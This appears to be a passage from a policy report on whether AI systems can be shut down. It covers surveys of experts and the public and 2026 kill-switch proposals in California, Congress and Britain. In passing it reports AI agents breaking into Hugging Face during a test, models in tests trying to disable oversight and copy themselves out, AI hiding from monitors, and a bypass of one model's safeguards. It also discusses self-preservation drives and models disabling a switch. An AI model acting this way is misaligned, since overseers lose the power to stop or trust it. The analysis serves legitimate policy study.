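Other pollsters have defined experts more broadly. In the *Harris AI Poll*, run for MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, the "tech experts" were 200 people who worked in technology, followed technology news, went to technology conferences and belonged to technology associations. They did not have to work on AI.

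None of these researchers looked separately at the people who would have to carry out a shutdown, such as data-centre operators and security staff. A professor of machine learning may know a lot about how models learn but very little about who can cut the power to a data centre.

### "We can always just turn off our AIs"

Field asked people to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One of them, "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", is more directly about shutdown than anything in the public polls. The table shows the average ratings for that statement and three related ones.

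| Statement (shortened) | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

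Some of the 65% who weren't in the 35% chose the neutral answer, so not all of them doubted the switch. The word "always" also makes the statement easy to reject. Someone who thinks a shutdown would work 99 times in 100 should disagree with it, and so should someone who thinks a company could stop its own servers but not copies of the AI on other people's computers.

The safety researchers' average of 1.29 is extremely low, but there were at most ten of them, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field was doing the research. Their answers are better evidence of what one circle of safety researchers thinks than of what the whole field thinks.

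Academics and safety researchers both leaned towards expecting advanced AI to develop a drive to stay on, academics only slightly less so, but academics were far more inclined to think that people could turn it off. Differing views on whether an AI would want to resist therefore probably don't explain most of the disagreement about shutdown. The groups may disagree about whether an AI could resist successfully, or whether copies would already be running elsewhere, but Field didn't ask people for their reasons.

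Field sorts the answers into two views of AI, as a "controllable tool" or as an "uncontrollable agent". People who trusted the off switch also tended to think that AI would have no goals of its own and that the risks were overstated. Trust in the switch also varied with how soon people wanted to build AI that beats the best human scientists. The off-switch statement's average rating was 3.4 among those who wanted such AI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

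The two outlooks are only tendencies, and many people must have held a mixture of both. It is also unclear which belief comes first. Researchers who are eager to build powerful AI have a motive to believe that someone could stop it, but doubting that anyone could is also a good reason not to build it.

### How likely do researchers think a catastrophe is?

Grace and colleagues also asked about losing control, but only as a cause of disaster. They asked 661 of their respondents how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median answer was 10%, and 51% gave a probability of at least 10%.

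Another 1,321 respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome from AI advances of any kind, and their median was 5%. Taken literally, the two results conflict, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two questions, and chance may explain some of the difference, but naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. Neither number is precise if a small change in wording can double the median.

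These probabilities are also weak evidence of what experts think about ordinary shutdowns. A researcher might expect companies to lose control of AI agents every month and still put the chance of extinction at 1%, if they thought people could repair the damage.

Most researchers (61%) thought it unlikely that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, while 20% thought it likely. An operator who can't learn an AI's real reasons will have more trouble deciding whether an alarm is false.

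Low response rates leave some doubt about these results. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had not bothered to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's organisers, answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that most participants could earn $50. The organisers also found the same 5% median among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

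That is a good answer to the claim that campaigners produced the 5%. It is less helpful about company staff, because the survey under-represents people who worked in industry, the group that includes the builders of frontier AI. Industry workers were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't.

The answers are also three years old, from before AI agents could run a campaign like the one against Hugging Face. In June 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reported that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was, but broadly agreed that AI systems at the time weren't capable enough to cause it. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summed up the answers to the 2023 survey's 2024 successor as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

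Researchers may have become more cautious since 2023, when 35% told Grace and colleagues that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future and 39% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The two surveys' questions differ too much to measure any change, but the newer result puts researchers fairly close to the public, 64% of whom told AP-NORC in October 2026 that AI was developing too fast.

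### The same questions for both groups

The best direct comparison comes from the Pew Research Center. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and put many of the same questions to AI experts based in the United States. On general mood the gap was enormous:

- 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.
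- 47% of experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public.
- 15% of experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public.

The gap nearly disappeared when Pew asked about control and regulation. Similar shares of experts and the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and similar shares worried that the government would regulate it too little. Control here means having a say in, for instance, whether a bank uses AI to judge a loan application, which has little to do with stopping a runaway system. The result on regulation is more relevant, because it shows that people can be enthusiastic about a technology without trusting the government to regulate it enough.

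MITRE also found the technology workers more willing than the public to rely on AI. This is unsurprising because its definition of the group covered people who attend technology conferences in their free time, and they probably already liked technology.

Experts and the public are about equally concerned about some specific dangers. Grace and colleagues compared their survey of AI researchers with a 2023 poll of American voters and found that about 80% of each group considered AI-generated misinformation an important concern. Both groups also seem to worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting by itself. When Grace and colleagues ranked 11 scenarios by how many researchers thought they deserved extreme concern, two about powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh and tenth, well behind dictators using AI to control their populations. In September 2026, Quinnipiac's respondents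 also seemed more worried about misuse.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the question about extinction from any kind of AI advance for the audience at a public event at Harvard. Before the event, the audience gave an average probability of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. The audience doesn't represent the public, because its members had chosen to attend an event about existential risk from AI. They also answered more than two years after the researchers did, and the wording was slightly different.

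Of 671 AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, 55% thought that the public's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. This seems at odds with their colleagues' own estimates of the risk. The researchers may have been thinking of public fears about robot armies, though, and people who misunderstand how a disaster would happen can still be right to worry about it.

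### Comparing the five ways a shutdown can fail

The surveys are much less useful for comparing experts' and the public's views on particular kinds of failure, because only one row of the table is based on a question that both groups answered.

| Way of failing | Experts | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | No data | No data | Unknown |
| Timing | Grace and colleagues: 61% doubt that users in 2028 will be able to know an AI's true reasons | No comparable question | Unknown |
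| Resistance | Field: 51% expect drives for self-preservation | Future of Life Institute: fewer than half know that AI can already act to prevent its own shutdown | Unclear, because the questions differ |
| Will | McClain and colleagues: many worry that regulation will be too weak | The same | Small |
| Cost | No data | No data on the harm a shutdown would do | Unknown |

The empty row for reach is the most frustrating. The security specialists quoted earlier worry a great deal about copies on machines that nobody can find, yet none of these researchers asked experts or the public about such copies. Field's statement comes closest, but someone who rejects it could be thinking of any of the five failures.

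The evidence on whether people would be willing to shut down an AI system is indirect. Weak regulation doesn't show that a manager would hesitate to shut a system down, although a company with no legal duty to do so has one less reason to. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that experts and the public both dislike the options for who would govern AI. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts in 2026 and found that one of their top concerns was that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. A government in that position might not dare to order a shutdown even if it knew which system to shut down.

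An existing kind of survey could fill the gaps. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a project that regularly asks computer scientists, economists and other specialists for forecasts about AI, and also surveys the general public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the latest round covered AI's overall effect on society. The organisers could add a question about shutdown for both groups.

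### Are experts calmer than the public?

Most experts are generally optimistic about AI. Besides Pew's results, a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, which Grace and colleagues cite, found that 72% were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end" and 17% were pessimistic.

Experts who are optimistic about AI may still see a serious risk. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Of those, 48% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more. An expert could therefore tell Pew that they are more excited than concerned about AI and also doubt that an off switch would always work.

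The public's estimates also may not be much higher. Some of the Americans who told YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity may have meant something like the researchers' 5% or 10%. Ordinary people's estimates can vary greatly with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues describe a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of the odds of rare events.

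Some groups of experts are less worried than others. Karger's team also asked several groups in 2022 for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. It is hard to say whether forecasting skill or knowledge of AI matters more when predicting an event with no precedent.

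### Are they more worried?

Some safety researchers and company staff are clearly worried about advanced AI. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Coxon added that many executives and senior researchers use milder words with the press. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, then said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

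These people know frontier AI far better than most conference authors do, so their warnings deserve attention. But the warnings don't show what a typical employee thinks. An engineer who considers the danger small has little reason to resign over it, and a post saying everything is fine would not get the 24 million views that Coxon's post did. An anonymous survey of staff at the leading companies, with a question about shutdown, would be much better evidence than either the warnings or the companies' reassurances.

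### Does doubt fall with knowledge?

Enthusiasm for AI seems to rise with expertise, at least when Pew compares experts with everyone else. But among the experts Field surveyed, those who knew more about "scalable oversight" were more doubtful that AI can always be shut down. The term refers to methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

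The 15% is only three or four people. Still, the pattern matches results from the Future of Life Institute's quiz, in which high scorers were more likely to call loss of control a good reason not to build superhuman AI.

Knowing how to build AI is another matter. The safety researchers in Field's survey were less familiar than their colleagues with some technical ideas in machine learning, and the colleagues mostly didn't know the safety literature. Of all respondents, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the coffee-fetching robot, or had heard only the name. (The paper's abstract gives the impression that just 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

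Field suggests that scepticism about the dangers may come more from not knowing these arguments than from rejecting them, but, as with the quiz, the worry may have come first. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to researchers' estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, but that those who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates. Here too, the thinking could be a cause or a result of their worry.

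Field also ran an experiment in which participants read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell about AI, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Participants then rated the statements again, and their answers had barely changed.

If experts trusted the off switch mainly because they didn't know the arguments, reading a good version of one might have weakened that trust. But only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large change. Five minutes of reading is also little exposure for someone who has worked on AI for years.

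## What happened when lawmakers proposed mandatory kill switches?

Several lawmakers tried to make AI kill switches compulsory in 2026, but by 20 October the United States had no national rule requiring one. One bill went to a committee in the House of Representatives, a single senator held up another, and the British government refused to support a similar power. The objectors mostly worried about who would control the switch, who might misuse it, and what else would stop working. They seldom argued that an AI would refuse to stop.

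### California's first attempt

California had considered the idea two years earlier. *Outcry from big AI firms over California AI kill switch bill* (2024) describes SB 1047, which the state's senate passed that May. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, report on their safety testing, and guarantee that they would not build models with hazardous capabilities, such as creating biological weapons. Many people in Silicon Valley attacked the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

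The switch was only one of several requirements, so the veto doesn't show that Newsom opposed the switch itself. In 2026 he issued an executive order on AI, and on 23 September he announced a group of experts whose work would include advancing a kill switch. Wintermeier (2026), in *Why calling for a ‘kill switch’ is the wrong way to think*, counts the order among the year's main attempts at kill switch regulation. But executive orders mainly direct a state's own agencies, so forcing companies to build a switch would probably require a new law.

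### What the House bill requires

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a national bill on 23 July 2026, days after news of the Hugging Face breach. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

- It runs an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
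- It offers the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

These conditions leave out most start-ups, and the bill also exempts anyone who runs or provides a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Because the first threshold is in dollars, a model of a given size could fall below it as computing gets cheaper. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would update the definitions every year and could correct for this.

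A covered company would have to be able to stop its model producing output, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. CISA would have 90 days to turn these requirements into rules. It would have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving a service that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether any of these steps could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid.

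The bill does not require companies to practise shutting down their AI systems. CISA would publish shutdown standards, but following them would be voluntary, and the bill's audits would begin only after a company reported that it had carried out a government order. Unless CISA's rules required drills, a company's first attempt to stop a busy system could come in a real emergency.

The bill's biggest gap is open-weight models, because hobbyists, universities and small hosting companies that run their own copies would fall outside it. When CISA updated the definitions, it would have to consider how companies release their models' parameters, so it could bring in more of the large hosting companies. Lieu based his own argument for urgency on models whose parameters stay private. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC on 6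 August that "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies.

### When the government could order a shutdown

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use any of these controls after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

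- Someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the AI down.
- The AI did something its developer or operator did not intend, and caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The AI hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- People lost control of the AI, which the bill defines as the AI pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

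The emergency power is narrower than some supporters suggested. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praising the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm." Under the bill, a credible risk can trigger the milder measures that CISA might require of companies, but the government can issue an emergency order only after an incident.

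The government might not have to wait long, however, because the definition of lost control is very broad. It could arguably cover an airline's booking agent that began seeking good customer ratings instead of charging the correct fares. Because the order must be proportionate, the Secretary would struggle to justify a full shutdown over underpriced tickets, but could perhaps order the company to suspend the agent.

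The company would have to keep a copy of the model and its records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed the order. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), penalties would reach $2 million a day for lacking the required switch and $20 million a day for ignoring an order.

These fines are meant to overcome a company's reluctance to stop a profitable system. A company that barely met the revenue threshold would owe a year's revenue in fines after 25 days. One that earned far more than $20 million a day from its model might find it cheaper to pay the fines, but the Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

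### Would it have helped in the summer's incidents?

Lieu's office said the bill addressed the problems behind two recent incidents, the Hugging Face breach and a dispute over Anthropic's newest models. The bill probably wouldn't have done much about either.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, and the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing." OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the whole episode was part of a test. The government could have replied that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and that the test was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. The government's reading seems more sensible, but the two sides shouldn't have to argue about it during an emergency.

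A shutdown order would also have come too late. OpenAI discovered the breach a week after the attack ended, and the government can't order a company to stop an attack neither knows about. The bill would require the company to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. That could help investigators prevent the next attack, but it is too slow to interrupt one in progress.

In the other case, the government did stop a model. Roll Call reports that in June, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, which let the model find security holes and show how to exploit them. The Commerce Department responded with export controls on Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

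Lieu's office called this an awkward use of export law, which is fair, since a rule about foreigners ended up cutting off Americans. But finding a way around a model's safeguards is probably not one of the bill's four incidents, in which case the Secretary could not have used the new emergency power and the government would still have needed the export law.

### One objection in the Senate

The idea returned to the news in September, after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and the heads of leading AI companies called for slower progress. On Monday 14 September, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggested making kill switches mandatory, Hall reports. Donald Trump opposed the idea as unnecessary regulation, according to Wintermeier. If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

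Two days after Clark's suggestion, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which any senator can block by objecting. The bill would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. The companies would decide whether to use the switch, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy's worst case was an AI that kept improving itself until people could no longer control it.

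Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology first and that such an open-ended rule could affect search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence and possible safeguards, but Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

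The House bill partly resolves Paul's question. A firm selling prescription software would need its own switch only if it met the revenue threshold and the other conditions. But software that relied on a frontier model could still stop working when someone shut that model down, so doctors would need a backup.

The Senate never voted on Kennedy's bill, although headlines said the Senate had blocked it. A single objection was enough to stop the faster procedure, so the outcome doesn't show how many senators opposed the bill. WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), a Fox News report carried by a Maryland radio station, quotes Kennedy himself saying there was "no appetite in my caucus" to act. The next day, Paul said it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor.

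Other AI bills had also stalled. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a bipartisan bill covering national security, civil liberties and jobs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that nobody could say when the Senate might vote on any of the three. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said of Congress, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

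Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still preparing an AI safety bill. Sources told Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that it was the only one with a chance before 2027. Thune, as majority leader, largely decides what the Senate votes on. The kill switch bills have little time left, because any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 expires and has to be introduced again.

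### Britain's refusal

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI, which also supported Lieu's bill, worked with Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, on an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the amendment would let a government minister order UK data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, as a last resort. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed his own amendment in the House of Lords and called it a "vital safety net".

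Sobel's amendment would cover criminals using an AI as well as an AI acting alone, because the definition of an emergency in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* includes attacks on computer systems "through autonomous or non-autonomous means". Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the intended trigger as a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security.

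On 11 September 2026 the government rejected the idea. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes a BBC report, the government's reason was that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access would do little to protect the country from superintelligence built in the United States.

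The government's argument is sound when the danger comes from abroad. If an agent on American servers attacked a British hospital, shutting down British data centres would not stop the agent and might take the hospital's records offline. But Sobel's amendment was meant for AI running in British data centres, which British officials can reach. Britain should not rely on such a power, because it cannot stop AI everywhere, but that limit is a weak reason to reject the power altogether.

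The table compares the main proposals. The government's opposition did not remove the amendments from Parliament, but it made them unlikely to become law.

| Proposal | Who could order a shutdown | What they could stop | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | The developer | Its own models | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after an incident | All or part of a large company's AI system | Still in committee on 15 September 2026 |
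| AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate | The company | Its own advanced models | Paul blocked the shortcut on 16 September 2026 |
| Sobel's amendment, UK | A government minister | Data centres in the UK | The government opposed it on 11 September 2026 |

### Could the switch cause the disaster?

A week after the House bill was introduced, Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen attacked it in a Washington Examiner article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*. They imagine a rogue AI that disables air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock its operators out, but call such scenarios science fiction and a poor basis for policy. They argue that a kill switch would not solve the problem its supporters worry about and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They would rather lawmakers focused on rigorous testing, secure design and systems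 that keep working when something fails.

The danger they describe is clearest when many organisations, such as hospitals, banks and power companies, use the same model. An attacker would normally have to break into each organisation to disrupt them all, but one with access to the model's kill switch could do it in a single step. An employee who pressed the switch by mistake could do the same damage.

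How much danger the bill would add depends on how companies comply. The Secretary would send an order and the company's own staff would carry it out, so the government would have no direct control over the systems. Companies that host their own models can already stop them, so attackers can already target those controls. The risk would grow if a company complied by building one fast control over all its systems, or if staff learned to obey emergency orders without checking them, because an attacker could forge an order.

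Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, supported the bill with a more optimistic comparison: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He argued that companies able to stop their agents would win customers' trust and release products sooner. He is probably right that a hospital would rather buy an AI it can stop. But shutting down a widely used model is more like stopping every car of the same make at once, including ambulances. The bill's gentler measures are a better answer to Bambauer and Nguyen, because a company that can suspend one account has less need to stop everything.

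### Too much power, and for whom?

A government that can order a shutdown could also use that power against a company it dislikes. Among other protections, the AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to report each order to Congress and lets a company ask a federal appeals court to review it within 60 days.

The company would also have 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who gave the order, to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The bill sets no expiry date for an order, so a company that could not persuade the Secretary or a court might have to stay shut down indefinitely.

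Kennedy's version avoids this by giving the switch only to companies. That protects them from a hostile government, but it relies on them to shut down their own products, and Michael Vermeer of RAND doubts they have the incentive to do so. Lawmakers have to decide whether they worry more that a government would use the switch too often or that companies would use it too rarely.

Klaassen and Frazier object that it is unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when. This is a fair criticism of the proposals as a group, though the House bill is clearer about who, because it names the Secretary. The bill's phrase "shut down such technology" could mean one version of a model or every version, a difference that delayed OpenAI by six days in July. Its broad definition of lost control makes the timing equally uncertain.

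Wintermeier objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it suggests that people can regain control by flipping a switch, and it hides the human decisions involved in overseeing a model and taking responsibility for it. The criticism applies more to the public debate than to the House bill, which, despite its name, lists several ways to slow or limit a system without shutting it down.

The name may nevertheless have helped win support for the bill. Lieu's office said 86% of voters supported "this exact kind" of shutdown capability. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, those voters had agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, a much more general idea than the bill.

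### Objectors who think the switch would work

Many members of the public fear that nobody could stop a powerful AI, but several objections to the bills depend on the kill switch working. An attacker could use one to cripple a hospital, or a government could use one to punish a company, only if it worked. Paul's question about doctors also depends on a working switch, because a broken one would not interrupt anyone's prescriptions.

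The British refusal is closer to the popular doubt, but the Cabinet Office was talking about systems in other countries, not systems that resist being shut down. Bambauer and Nguyen question whether a switch would stop a rogue AI, but they warn mainly about the damage the switch could do to everyone else.

The bill's supporters talk more than its critics do about AI systems resisting human control. Lieu warned that AI systems can "even resist human intervention." Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute pointed to tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Two of the four incidents in the bill, interfering with a shutdown and hiding from a monitor, are forms of such resistance.

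Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* pointed out that a model clever enough to do these things might also disable the switch. Supporters can answer that companies should install the controls before models become good at defeating them. That is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it makes the lack of compulsory drills harder to defend, because a company that never tests its switch against a model that resists won't know when the switch is no longer good enough.
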